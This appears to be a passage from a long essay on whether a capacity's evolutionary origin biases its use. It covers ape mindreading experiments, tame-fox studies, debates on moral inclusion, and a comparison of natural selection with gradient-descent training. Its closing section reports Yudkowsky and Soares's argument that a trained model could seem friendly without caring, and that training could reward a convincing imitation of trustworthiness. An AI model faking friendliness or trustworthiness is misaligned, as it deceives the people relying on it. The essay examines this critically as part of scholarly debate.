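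An ape could do well with the helper without understanding him, though. About nine times in ten, the apes first looked at the piece he pointed at, and they tended to take whatever they looked at first. This habit got them food with the helper but not with the competitor. In the earlier experiments, both gestures had drawn the apes' attention to the right container. MacLean and Hare mention other possible reasons for the discrepancy. Human surrogate mothers had cared for most of the sanctuary apes when they were young, so these apes were used to helpful pointing. The competitor may also have been too mild. Hare and Tomasello's competitor had shown displeasure when a chimpanzee found the food, and had eaten it himself when the chimpanzee chose wrongly.

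The same apes later searched for hidden food while the experimenter pointed helpfully from about five centimetres away. In the first session, those who had met him as a helper a week earlier found the food 79 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who had met him as a competitor. By the second session the two groups did not differ significantly. The apes' earlier experience with the man affected how they used his gestures, but ten friendly trials were enough to change that effect.

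### One apparatus, two sets of payoffs

A fair comparison would vary only whether the two players' interests agree. *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues, 2017) came close. Two apes of the same species faced each other across an apparatus. The first ape could see all of it and chose which part to act on. The second ape chose next, but a barrier blocked its view of some parts.

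In the cooperative condition, both apes got food if the second chose the same part as the first, so the first ape's best choice was a part its partner could see. In the competitive condition, the second ape still tried to match the first, but the first got food only if their choices differed, so its best choice was a part behind the barrier. In both conditions, the first ape had to consider what the other could see but did not have to assume that the other was being kind.

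Grueneisen and colleagues gave twelve chimpanzees and bonobos 24 trials in each condition. The apes chose correctly in 67.7 per cent of cooperative trials, clearly better than chance, and in 44.1 per cent of competitive trials, not reliably different from chance. The researchers also gave four-year-old children six trials each with a puppet as the other player. One group of 24 children cooperated with the puppet, and another group competed against it. The children showed the reverse pattern, choosing correctly in 52.8 per cent of cooperative trials, close to chance, and in 70.8 per cent of competitive trials.

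A correct choice is a visible one in the cooperative condition and a hidden one in the competitive condition. The scores therefore also tell us how often the players chose in the open:

| | Correct, cooperating | Correct, competing | Visible choices, cooperating | Visible choices, competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | 67.7% | 44.1% | 67.7% | 55.9% |
| Children | 52.8% | 70.8% | 52.8% | 29.2% |

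Both apes and children chose in the open more often when being seen was to their advantage. The difference was about 12 percentage points for the apes and 24 for the children, and was statistically significant for both. A simple preference for visible options could not explain it, because that would have raised the number of visible choices equally in both conditions. The apes also did not seem to be learning a rule during the experiment, since they did not improve over the sessions and their performance did not drop when the researchers moved the barrier.

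This is strong evidence that apes' ability to consider what others see is not limited to competition. If it were, they should have failed in the cooperative condition, but they did best there. Nanay (2020) argues in *Vicarious representation* that the most convincing ape experiments require only that an ape represent an object in relation to another animal, for example as something that animal could eat, without attributing any mental state to it. But this argument applies to the contests over food as well. Whether or not the ability is mindreading, apes can apparently use it with partners as well as rivals.

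Grueneisen and colleagues warn against concluding from the scores that apes are better mindreaders when they cooperate. Many other experiments have found chimpanzees using such skills successfully in competition. The apes in this study had passed training tests in both conditions but may still have understood the cooperative set-up better. Hiding a choice might also be unusually difficult when the ape has to move the rewards and anticipate what a rival will see afterwards. In a similar experiment by another team, chimpanzees revealed food to a person who would give it to them but failed to conceal food from a competitor.

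The apes might also have preferred visible options in general, which would have helped them in one condition and hurt them in the other. To check, the researchers let apes choose among four baited trays while a passive partner watched. The apes chose visible trays 51.9 per cent of the time, so they seem to have had no such preference, at least when nothing depended on the partner.

The children's scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of understanding. After the game, an experimenter asked the children where it had been easier to win. Those who had cooperated answered more accurately than those who had competed, although they had made worse choices. The cooperating children seem to have known something they did not use while playing.

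Moll and Tomasello's evolutionary account predicts that apes, and perhaps humans, should be better at judging what others can see when those others are rivals. The children's choices fit this prediction, but the apes' choices contradict it. A result from twelve apes and one unusual apparatus is hardly enough to reject the account, but it suggests that the details of a task can matter more than whether the animals are competing.

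### Pointing for someone who has not seen

The apes in Grueneisen and colleagues' experiment could cooperate without telling one another anything. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested whether apes would communicate with a partner who lacked information. Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, each sat across a table from a man while a second experimenter hid food under one of three cups. The bonobo always saw where the food went and got to eat it if the man found it.

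In practice trials the man also watched the food being hidden, then turned over the right cup. The bonobos learned that he would help if he knew where the food was, and they rarely pointed. In the test trials, a barrier stood between the man and the cups while the other experimenter hid the food. The barrier had a window on 24 trials, so he could see which cup she used, and no window on another 24. After she removed the barrier, he looked over the cups for ten seconds and wondered aloud where the food was. He did this on every trial so that his behaviour gave no clue to what he knew.

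When the man had not seen the food, the bonobos pointed sooner, and the odds that they would point were more than three times as high as when he had seen it. When they pointed, they usually chose the right cup. In a control experiment, Nyota pointed more for a man who had not seen the food than when nobody was there, so his pointing was not just reaching for the food.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence the man, but doubt that they thought of him as ignorant. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key outside the window. When a stranger walks by, the prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but can still see that banging on the window and pointing at the key might help. A bonobo that had no idea what the man knew would likewise have good reason to point.

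Royka and Santos want evidence that bonobos have specific expectations about what an ignorant person will do, which would show that the apes understand ignorance. For example, the apes might expect the person to look for information, or be surprised if he found a reward on his first try among fifty hiding places.

In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) answer that the bonobos may have made such a prediction, that the man was unlikely to find the food without help. They add that other experiments suggest apes can keep track of false beliefs, so it would not be surprising if apes also understood ignorance. But they agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out the other interpretation, and endorse the proposed tests.

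Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, raises a different objection. During practice, the bonobos had learned that they would get food without pointing, and the trials with the window looked much like practice, so they may have continued not to point. When the barrier had no window, a bonobo that did not point got food only about a third of the time, so it had a reason to point more. It might also have learned from earlier contact with humans that pointing usually works. Tauzin mentions an experiment with more animals and no such practice, in which apes and human infants both adjusted their pointing, but only the infants did so in a way that gave ignorant partners more relevant information.

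Townrow and Krupenye partly anticipated this in their original paper. They found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test, which counts against the idea that failed trials taught them to point but does not rule out habits they had picked up beforehand. They also think apes may need to be proficient at pointing, and to know that their partner will help if he can, before they show what they understand.

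Tauzin's objection matters more for the competitive cognition hypothesis than Royka and Santos's. If Royka and Santos are right, the bonobos still noticed when a cooperative partner knew where the food was and didn't bother to point, which would still be mindreading in a cooperative setting. If Tauzin is right, they may not have been mindreading at all. The study tested only three bonobos, and only one of them did the control experiment, so it adds promising but not decisive evidence against a limit.

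The bonobos wanted the food and needed the man to find it, so they had a selfish reason to inform him. An animal can therefore use what it knows about a partner to cooperate without wanting to benefit the partner. Dogs may be similar. *Dogs, Canis familiaris, communicate with humans to request but not to inform* (Kaminski, Neumann and colleagues, 2011) reports that dogs indicated an object's location more often when they wanted it themselves than when the human wanted it.

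The alarm calls of wild chimpanzees are a better candidate for selfless informing, because the chimpanzees gave more calls about a nearby snake when their companions had not noticed it. But Townrow and Krupenye point out that the callers might have been reacting to their companions' behaviour or to their own alarm.

### Foxes bred for tameness

When apes cooperate badly, they may lack the right motive rather than the ability to read their partners. A breeding experiment with foxes offers some evidence that a change in temperament can bring out a social skill. In the 1950s the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk, choosing those that were least fearful and aggressive towards people. Nobody selected the foxes for their ability to understand people, and Hare told Smithsonian Magazine that they "hadn't been selected to be smarter" but for "niceness".

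Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes four experiments that Hare and his colleagues published in 2005. They compared the tame foxes with dog puppies and with foxes from a line not bred for tameness. In one experiment, a person hid food in one of two bowls, then pointed and looked at the bowl with the food. Eleven tame fox kits found the food about as often as eleven puppies did. Without these cues, the tame kits could not reliably find the food, so they were probably not relying on smell.

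In another experiment the ordinary foxes also followed the gesture better than chance, so breeding for tameness had not created the ability from nothing, but the tame foxes followed it significantly more often. Two further experiments suggest what had changed. A person touched one of two toys, which moved and made a small noise, then pushed both toys closer to the fox. The tame foxes preferred the toy the person had touched, but the ordinary foxes did not. When an object seemed to move the toy instead, the two groups did not differ reliably. The ordinary foxes were also more likely to choose a toy that an object had moved than one that a person had moved. They evidently noticed what had happened to the toys, and the person's involvement seems to have deterred them.

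Hare and colleagues concluded that fear and lack of interest had kept the ordinary foxes from applying an existing skill to humans. Temperament could also work indirectly, because a relaxed fox may watch people more and so learn more from them, even during a few play sessions. The researchers tried to limit this by testing kits only a few months old that had had little contact with humans. A kit might also follow a pointing arm just because the arm catches its eye, so the experiments are better evidence about how temperament affects responses to people than about mindreading in the full sense.

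Critics have challenged other conclusions from the breeding programme. In *Famous Fox Domestication Experiment Challenged*, published in *The Scientist*, Makowski reports the objection that the foxes were not wild to begin with, which makes the programme a poor model of how wild animals become domestic. This matters less for the comparison of gestures, which only requires that breeders selected the two lines differently.

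The fox results also suggest a simpler explanation of why dogs are so responsive to people, which is that domestication may have selected them mainly for being calm and friendly. In *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs* (2002), Hare, Brown and colleagues had suggested that it selected dogs for a set of social abilities, because they found that puppies with little human contact could use human signals to find food, while human-raised wolves could not. Dogs also show the opposite pattern to Herrmann and Tomasello's apes. According to *Understanding of human communicative motives in domestic dogs* (2011), they find food more readily when a person points helpfully than when a person forbids them to take it, and tone of voice and context matter more than the gesture.

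### When partners have to share

Competition over food may limit when chimpanzees use their social skills, since a weaker partner gains nothing from cooperating if a stronger one then eats all the food. *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* (Melis and Rossano, 2022) describes a pair of handles that two chimpanzees had to pull at the same time to release a single cherry. One adult male learned to pull whenever a two-year-old female did, and when he got tired of waiting for her, he sometimes caught her and brought her to the apparatus. He understood that he needed a partner, but he took nearly all the fruit, so she had little reason to cooperate.

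Melis and Rossano review experiments with mixed results on whether chimpanzees try to re-engage a reluctant partner. The three human-raised chimpanzees that Moll and Tomasello discuss never did. Another chimpanzee asked a human for help by taking his hand, looking at his face and whimpering, but she never asked the chimpanzee who was supposed to pull with her. In a game on two touchscreens, some chimpanzees gestured to a partner who had stopped taking turns. Apes also seem better at producing signals that suit the situation than at using information they receive, which fits their difficulty with pointing. This uneven pattern of skill does not divide neatly into rivalry and cooperation.

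The evidence that chimpanzees are biased towards competition by default is therefore stronger for their motives than for their mindreading. They often use their social skills to compete, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they read minds more accurately when they do. A motive to monopolise food could explain most of this competitive use, even if mindreading first evolved for another purpose.

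Bonobos are a useful comparison because they and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about two million years ago and seem to have similar mindreading abilities. MacLean and Hare found no overall difference in how well the two species used helpful or competitive gestures. But Hare, Melis and colleagues found in *Tolerance allows bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task* (2007) that bonobos were more successful than chimpanzees at cooperating to get food when one animal could easily take it all. They think selection on temperament may partly explain such differences. If so, the two species inherited much the same capacity from the same origin but now use it differently because one is more willing to share.

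## Evolved responses that depend on circumstances: the case of moral inclusion

Bonobos may share more readily than chimpanzees because selection changed their temperament. Human societies also differ in how they treat outsiders, but some have changed too fast for genetic evolution to be the main reason. In Britain, a mass movement turned the public against slavery within about fifty years.

Philosophers disagree about what such changes tell us about human nature. Their debate is mainly about moral concern rather than mindreading, but the problem is similar. They ask whether people can come to care about everyone else if they evolved to care about their own group.

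### The case for a limit

Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, describe and reject a view that they call *evoconservatism*. They call a morality *exclusivist* if it gives full moral standing only to some favoured group, and *inclusivist* if it rejects such restrictions, whether they depend on race, nationality or species. The evoconservative argument has four premises:

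1. Human nature determines how much moral progress is possible.
2. Human nature is a product of evolution.
3. Our evolved nature strongly favours exclusivist morality.
4. Culture can do little to change this preference.

The third premise comes from a popular account of how morality began. Early humans hunted large, dangerous animals together, and nobody would have kept joining the hunt if the strongest hunter had taken all the meat. Groups that enforced fair shares and punished cheats therefore ate better. They also fought better and took land from less cooperative groups. But a group that was equally generous to its rivals would have lost these advantages, so selection favoured people who were kind to insiders and wary of everyone else.

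The psychologist Jonathan Haidt concludes that love within groups "may be the most we can accomplish". The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner think that individual altruism is unlikely to extend to physically and culturally distant people, so they argue against an international legal order that treats everyone's interests equally. As Buchanan and Powell point out, a limit on love would restrict morality only if people had to love strangers to treat them decently.

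The historical account is also uncertain. Archaeologists have found no direct evidence of war from the period when morality probably emerged. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly argues that war in the proper sense began only with farming, and the philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks that cooperation came before war and made it possible. Buchanan and Powell still think that conflict between groups shaped morality, partly because people in every culture favour their own group, and children start to do so at about three. But since this favouritism is used as evidence of the conflict, it would be circular to use the conflict as evidence that the favouritism is inherited.

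### From "evolved for" to "limited to"

Even if morality evolved to unite groups against their rivals, people might still be able to care about outsiders. An adaptation can vary with circumstances, as in plants that have evolved to grow tall in a crowded forest and wide in an open field. We cannot infer how much a trait varies in this way just from knowing that selection produced it, so evoconservatives need separate evidence that culture can do little to change exclusivist morality.

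Evoconservatives might mean that inclusivist morality is an aspiration people will never live by, that it cannot last, or that it has already spread about as far as it can. Each of these would be a limit. They might instead mean only that attempts to extend moral concern will meet resistance, which would be a default bias. Buchanan and Powell largely accept this more modest claim and reject the others.

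Buchanan and Powell argue that many people already live by an inclusivist morality. Laws in many countries protect animals from cruelty, and governments spend a good deal on people with severe disabilities, who may never be able to reciprocate. Many voters support these policies even though they gain nothing from them. An evoconservative could object that rich countries spend only a tiny share of their income on the world's poor. But people can break a moral rule and still be influenced by it, as most people are by the rule against lying.

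The prediction that inclusivist morality cannot last has little support. Human rights law is fairly new, but so are modern states and the global market, and few people expect those to collapse soon. The claim that moral concern has reached its limit is even harder to defend. Citizens of modern countries already pay taxes to help millions of compatriots they will never meet. If minds that evolved in small bands can do this, it is unclear why they could not also extend some concern to people in other countries.

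Perhaps inclusivist morality is an old response that new circumstances trigger by mistake. Children who grow up together on an Israeli kibbutz rarely marry one another, apparently because growing up together triggers a mechanism that evolved to prevent incest between siblings. Similarly, a photograph of a starving child abroad might trigger sympathy that evolved for people nearby or, on the caregiving account of empathy, for one's own young. Buchanan and Powell doubt that this is the whole explanation, since many victims of the Rwandan genocide were killed at close range by their neighbours. Even if it were, we would not know how much further such sympathy could extend.

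### A rule instead of a fixed response

Buchanan and Powell suggest that humans inherited a capacity for both kinds of morality, and that their circumstances influence which one they develop. They compare this capacity to one in water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water as they develop. Armour slows a flea down and takes energy to build, so a flea in safe water does better without it. Biologists call a trait *adaptively plastic* if it takes different forms in different conditions and selection favoured this flexibility.

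On this model, exclusivist morality is like the armour. People become hostile to outsiders when they detect signs that in the past usually meant danger from other groups, such as violence, infectious disease or competition for scarce food. But people who drive strangers away also lose chances to trade with them, marry them and form alliances.

We can use some invented numbers to see why selection might favour such a rule. Suppose that trusting a dangerous stranger costs a group 9 points, and that shunning a harmless one costs 1 point in lost trade. In one valley half of all strangers are dangerous, and in another only 2 per cent are. A group that spends half its time in each valley pays the following average costs per meeting:

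| Policy | Dangerous valley | Peaceful valley | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust | 4.50 | 0.18 | 2.34 |
| Always shun | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Trust only in the peaceful valley | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

The flexible policy is best, as long as the group can tell which valley it is in. But if no valleys were peaceful, a group that shunned everyone would do just as well. Buchanan and Powell therefore need evidence that early groups sometimes gained from dealing peacefully with one another. They point to signs of long-distance trade, and to marriages and military alliances between groups, which are common among hunter-gatherers.

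On these assumptions, a group should shun strangers whenever more than one in ten is dangerous, even if most are harmless. Buchanan and Powell think the harms from the two kinds of error were similarly unequal for our ancestors. Trusting the wrong stranger could be fatal, while needless suspicion usually meant only a missed opportunity. Selection would then have favoured people who were quick to see a threat, and their descendants would often see one where none existed.

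The comparison with the flea is imperfect. Buchanan and Powell note that morality can be more or less exclusive, so a dial may be a better image than a switch. Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, points out that a water flea responds to predators only during a short period early in life, and then keeps or lacks its armour permanently. She thinks the argument would work better if people could become more or less exclusivist throughout their lives. This seems right, because much of Buchanan and Powell's evidence concerns adults whose attitudes change when times get worse.

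Buchanan and Powell's case against evoconservatism does not depend on selection having favoured flexibility. Perhaps the earliest humans lived in small family groups and helped anyone they met, since almost everyone they met was a relative. As groups grew and came into contact, those that learned to favour insiders would have prospered. People would still be able to help everyone or favour insiders, even though selection had never favoured the ability to switch between the two. Clarke wonders why Buchanan and Powell do not go further and consider an entirely cultural origin for morality.

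This fallback is enough to reject a limit, but it gives us less reason to expect disease or scarcity to make people hostile. That prediction depends on selection having made us sensitive to these particular signs of danger.

### When moral concern spreads and shrinks

Buchanan and Powell draw three hypotheses from their model. The first is that inclusivist morality is a *luxury good*, likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which their ancestors evolved. The second is that a society can lose its gains in moral inclusion if those conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. The third is that ordinary mental biases and unreliable sources of information can lead people to believe falsely that the conditions have returned, especially when someone powerful benefits from the belief.

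The argument for the luxury-good hypothesis relies mostly on history. The campaign against slavery succeeded in a Britain that was richer and safer than ever before, and racism and hostility to foreigners tend to increase during economic downturns. When the institutions that keep the peace between groups break down, as in failed states and war zones, people become more loyal to their own group and more distrustful of others. Outbreaks of deadly diseases such as Ebola have led people far from any danger to support harsh treatment of immigrants.

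These are correlations. Wealth and safety usually come with literacy, a free press and stable government, any of which might make people more inclusive. Buchanan and Powell consider favourable conditions necessary but not sufficient, so their hypothesis is consistent with some rich societies having kept slaves. A better test of it would be whether poor and insecure societies ever become widely and lastingly inclusivist.

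They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money with a stranger. If the stranger rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People from societies with well-developed markets tend to offer fairer shares. This is good evidence that treatment of strangers varies with social conditions, but it does not show that threat explains the variation. People who often trade with strangers may just have learned what counts as a fair offer.

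The evidence that false beliefs can make people lose inclusive attitudes is more vivid. Buchanan and Powell describe a manual that told schoolteachers in Nazi Germany to teach children the Golden Rule but make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as plague-carrying rats, and propaganda before the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. Such images make the victims seem less than human, and they suggest disease, one of the dangers that, according to the model, people evolved to notice.

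This kind of propaganda may affect mindreading as well as concern. Propagandists often claim that their victims reason poorly, barely feel pain or lack normal human emotions. Someone who believes this has little reason to wonder what the victims think or feel. British abolitionists did the opposite. They published drawings of the conditions on slave ships and organised speaking tours by freed slaves, whose arguments showed audiences how well the speakers could reason.

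The model may be able to explain any outcome. If people in a poor country are hostile to foreigners, we can blame poverty, and if people in a rich country are hostile, we can say that they must feel threatened. Buchanan and Powell reply that philosophers of science no longer treat falsifiability as the main test of a theory, and that their theory brings together many separate findings. That reply is weak when the doubt is whether threat causes the hostility. It would be better to measure how threatened people feel without asking about their attitudes to outsiders, and then see whether feeling threatened predicts later changes in those attitudes.

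### Whether the reply concedes too much

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, argues that the luxury-good hypothesis supports evoconservatism. People most need to become more inclusive in places with poverty and violent conflict, which is where, according to Buchanan and Powell, they are least likely to do so. Large, prosperous cities may make their residents more tolerant, but people have to settle many of their conflicts before they can build such cities. Sauer concludes that "for most intents and purposes, evolutionary conservatism is correct."

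This is a serious practical objection, but it does not bring back the limit. If people can become inclusive once they are safe, making them safer may help, and it is often possible to do so without first changing how they feel about outsiders. For example, a government might control an epidemic only to protect its own citizens, and so remove one cause of hostility to foreigners. Buchanan and Powell recommend such measures, including better public health and economic development.

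Sauer's remedy is to rely less on concern for others. In a market, a baker feeds people he has never thought about because he wants their money. In a democracy, a politician who wants power has to offer something to a majority of voters. Such institutions can make people useful to strangers without making them kinder. But they work best for people who have something to trade or a vote to cast. Animals have neither, and some severely disabled people have little of either, so they still depend on others who care about them or at least accept duties towards them.

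Sauer also suggests changing people's disgust responses, since disgust seems to vary with culture much more easily than empathy does. People who stop feeling disgust at interracial marriage may stop opposing it without becoming more compassionate. Changing what disgusts people would reduce some kinds of discrimination but do little for people who suffer mainly because others are indifferent to them.

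Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, accept Buchanan and Powell's explanation as far as it goes, but argue that it cannot account for inclusion in the full sense that Buchanan and Powell intend. They think it even rules out such inclusion, because Buchanan and Powell treat human altruism as essentially parochial. The charge has some basis, since Buchanan and Powell describe altruism and exclusivism as two aspects of the same adaptation. Removing a threat might make people less hostile to outsiders without making them care what happens to those outsiders.

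Buchanan and Powell recognise this gap. They expect that groups in peaceful times often treated one another well only because they benefited from it, and they explain deeper inclusion partly by *open-ended normativity*, the capacity to examine and revise moral rules. Someone who thinks it wrong to beat a child may come to see no good reason why the child's nationality should matter. Such reasoning could extend a rule further than sympathy alone would. But people also have to want to follow the revised rule, and Buchanan and Powell say more about the conditions that help such reasoning spread than about where this motive comes from.

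Sterelny, in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress*, also rejects evoconservatism, but offers a different account of how moral thinking evolved and why it is flexible. He argues that Buchanan and Powell assume more inclusion is better, without answering those who think obligations arise from particular relationships. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), reviewing Buchanan and Powell's book, similarly stress that attachments to family, friends and community are part of a good life. These objections concern which morality we should want, and leave open whether people can extend their concern further.

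### Telling a conditional rule from a fixed bias

Buchanan and Powell's model suggests another way a capacity's origin could affect its present use. People might inherit a rule that makes one response more likely in some circumstances and another in others, rather than a bias that is much the same everywhere. The capacity could then seem cooperative in one place and competitive in another, even though people in both inherited the same rule.

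Mindreading might work like this too. Suppose a man's neighbour borrows his ladder and doesn't return it. In a quiet year he assumes she forgot, but after several burglaries in the street he suspects she means to keep it. He can think of either explanation at any time, but the burglaries make the suspicious one come to mind first.

Researchers could distinguish a conditional rule from a fixed bias by varying the signs of threat. If the bias is fixed, people should favour their own group about as much in safe conditions as in dangerous ones, whereas under a conditional rule hostility should rise when the signs appear and fade when they go. Researchers should assign the signs at random, for example by having only some participants read about an epidemic, because people who live in dangerous places differ from others in many other ways.

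A change in response would not show that people inherited the rule, because anyone who can learn will be more careful when danger increases. Better evidence would be that people react to signs of ancient dangers even when they know they are safe, and react less to modern dangers that are just as serious. A rumour of disease among foreigners might make people hostile even after they learn nobody is infectious, while an equally credible rumour that foreigners were driving badly might not. If people responded only to the risk as they understood it, learning would be enough to explain their behaviour.

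Buchanan and Powell report that favouritism towards one's own group varies less between cultures and situations than hostility to other groups does. This is roughly what we would expect if favouritism were closer to a fixed bias and hostility depended on circumstances. If so, people may give most of their help to their own group even when they feel no threat from anyone else.

Culture can also make a conditional response look fixed. Buchanan and Powell discuss the tradition in the American South of answering insults with violence, which some researchers trace to settlers whose ancestors herded livestock in lawless country, where a reputation for revenge deterred thieves. The tradition has outlasted those conditions by many generations. Hostility may therefore persist in a safe place because parents teach it to their children. Comparing children who live in equally safe places but whose families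 have different traditions would help to test this.

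## Natural selection compared with gradient-based training

Genes and upbringing both connect people to circumstances their ancestors faced. A language model has no such ancestors, but it does have a history of training by engineers. Research on animals and people suggests that a capacity can serve goals unrelated to its origin, but that the origin can still leave a default bias. How far either finding applies to AI depends on what training has in common with natural selection.

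### How each process works

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use these conditions to compare AI with living things.

Suppose that one animal in a hundred carries a gene variant that makes it better at noticing what its rivals have seen. Carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring and always pass the variant on. The number of carriers for every 99 non-carriers rises from 1 to 1.1 in the next generation, then to 1.21, and after about 48 generations carriers make up half the population. Meanwhile, mutations keep producing new variants, whether or not they would help, and most are useless or harmful.

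A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, with fixed rules for using them to turn an input into an output. To train it, engineers choose a measure of error. A computer runs the network on some examples and calculates how the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with new examples.

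Take a network with a single parameter, w, which multiplies the input. When the input is 2 the output should be 6, so w ought to be 3, but it starts at 1. The output is therefore 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, which means that the error falls as w rises. The computer multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from w:

w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

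The squared error is now 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the squared error to about 2.07. The steps get smaller as w approaches 3 because the slope gets shallower.

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, adjusts billions of parameters to reduce the network's error in predicting the next word of a text. In post-training, engineers use examples and rewards to turn the network into an assistant.

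*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as a kind of selection, because it accumulates small improvements, but not as natural selection, because the changes are not random. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) draws a closer parallel. A large network's random starting parameters provide variation, and gradient descent then strengthens the patterns that happen to be useful and weakens the rest.

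Gradient descent does not have to wait for a lucky mutation, so it can correct a fault soon after the fault starts to raise the error. This weakens the argument that a capacity's origin leaves biases in it, but only for biases that affect the error engineers measure. Training has no tendency to remove other biases, because the slope is zero. Gradient descent can also get stuck when every small change makes things worse, much as giraffes got stuck with seven neck bones.

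### A genome and a set of parameters

Natural selection changes brains indirectly. It alters the mix of genes in a population, the genes guide the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns. Gradient descent directly changes a neural network's parameters, which function roughly like the connections between brain cells.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, emphasize this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe the genome as a narrow bottleneck. Comparing the genome with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, gives a rough idea of how narrow it is. Each DNA base is one of four chemicals, so it takes two bits to record.

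| | Number of units | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion bases | 2 bits | 750 megabytes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion parameters | 2 bytes | 810 gigabytes |

The model takes up about a thousand times as much storage as the genome, but storage doesn't measure how much information was learned. The model's parameters took up just as much space before training, when they were random numbers. Much of the genome is repetitive, and much of the rest helps build livers and bones as well as brains.

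A more useful comparison is how much each process can learn in one step. If half of all offspring survive to breed, then by the simplest count their survival conveys one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The true limit depends on how many offspring die, whether the species reproduces sexually, and other factors, but Yudkowsky and Soares put it at a handful of bits per generation for our ancestors. A batch of text gives gradient descent a separate adjustment for every parameter. Many of these adjustments are redundant, but a network can plausibly still learn more from a thousand batches than selection can add to a genome in a thousand generations.

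A genome holds too little information to specify the right response to every neighbour in every situation. Selection therefore has to rely on rough, general tendencies, such as a taste for fat or concern at a cry, and people carry these into situations their ancestors never met. This helps explain why evolutionary origins leave biases in people. A neural network has more room for specific habits, so it may need general tendencies less.

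That extra room also weakens the lesson that mindreading can serve any goal. People seem to use much the same understanding of false beliefs to comfort, teach and cheat. But a network could in principle learn one set of patterns for consoling people and a largely separate set for bargaining with them, and be good at only one. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that the language models of 2024 were a little like this, huge collections of fairly shallow, heavily overlapping patterns. By August 2025 they thought newer models were less shallow.

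### Friendliness as a shortcut

Yudkowsky and Soares use the bottleneck to explain why some people are truly kind. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. One way to seem like a good friend is to know exactly when others will notice a kindness, when a lie is safe and when a betrayal will benefit you. But a genome has no room for such a detailed guide, and our ancestors had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out the details themselves. It was simpler for selection to produce people who really cared about their friends.

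A model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could seem friendly in all of them without caring about anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should not expect an AI to be friendly even if we trained it in a perfect copy of our ancestors' environment.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, also a supplement to the book, describes another shortcut. Like Goldman, it suggests that people use their own minds to model other people's and feel some of what they imagine, which may be why we wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. The shortcut works because human brains are so alike. A network has no human body and does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain from the outside.

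Nichols's evidence from toddlers counts somewhat against this account, and human concern for others may have begun with parental care instead. But neural networks have no evolutionary history of caring for young either, so Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right that AI systems lack empathy even if they are wrong about its source in humans.

A bigger problem for the bottleneck argument is that every animal has a small genome, but few animals are friendly to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most evolved species differ from us in this respect, and mention that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. A small genome therefore cannot be enough to produce kindness. It must have combined with something about our ancestors' social lives, and we do not know exactly what.

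A genome does not need to encode how to deceive if a brain can learn it. In a short experiment by Ding and colleagues, three-year-olds learned to deceive. Selection might have produced children who cared only about themselves and learned from experience when kindness would benefit them. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that friendship evolved before our ancestors could learn this reliably, and that mistakes would have been harmful. That may be true, but it depends on how clever our ancestors were when they began to make friends, which is hard to check.

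*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes a common reply from people who are more hopeful about AI, which is that an AI is under roughly the same pressures that made humans nice. Its mind also has to be small compared with the problems it faces, and it lives among others who treat it better if they can trust it. However, these pressures would reward a convincing imitation of trustworthiness just as much, unless people can tell the difference.

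If the bottleneck argument is right, cooperation may have made humans kind only because they had small genomes and limited brains, and cooperative training might not make a network kind. This weakens the hope that cooperative origins leave a bias toward kindness. The argument does not support the fear that a network inherits a tendency toward rivalry.

### Simple solutions in training and evolution

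The bottleneck argument depends on selection favouring simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simplicity, and there is good evidence that this bias is strong in small networks.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained small networks to answer yes or no to strings of seven 0s and 1s. In one experiment the networks learned the right answers for 64 of the 128 possible strings, and the researchers tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ different rules fit any given set of 64 answers, and a learner that chose among these at random would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better than chance when the true rule was simple, but badly when it was very complicated.

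To find out why, the researchers gave untrained networks random parameters a hundred million times. Simple rules came up far more often than complicated ones. Drawing the parameters from a wider range weakened this bias, and networks trained from those starting points did worse on simple rules. So networks seem to find simple rules largely because so many parameter settings produce them.

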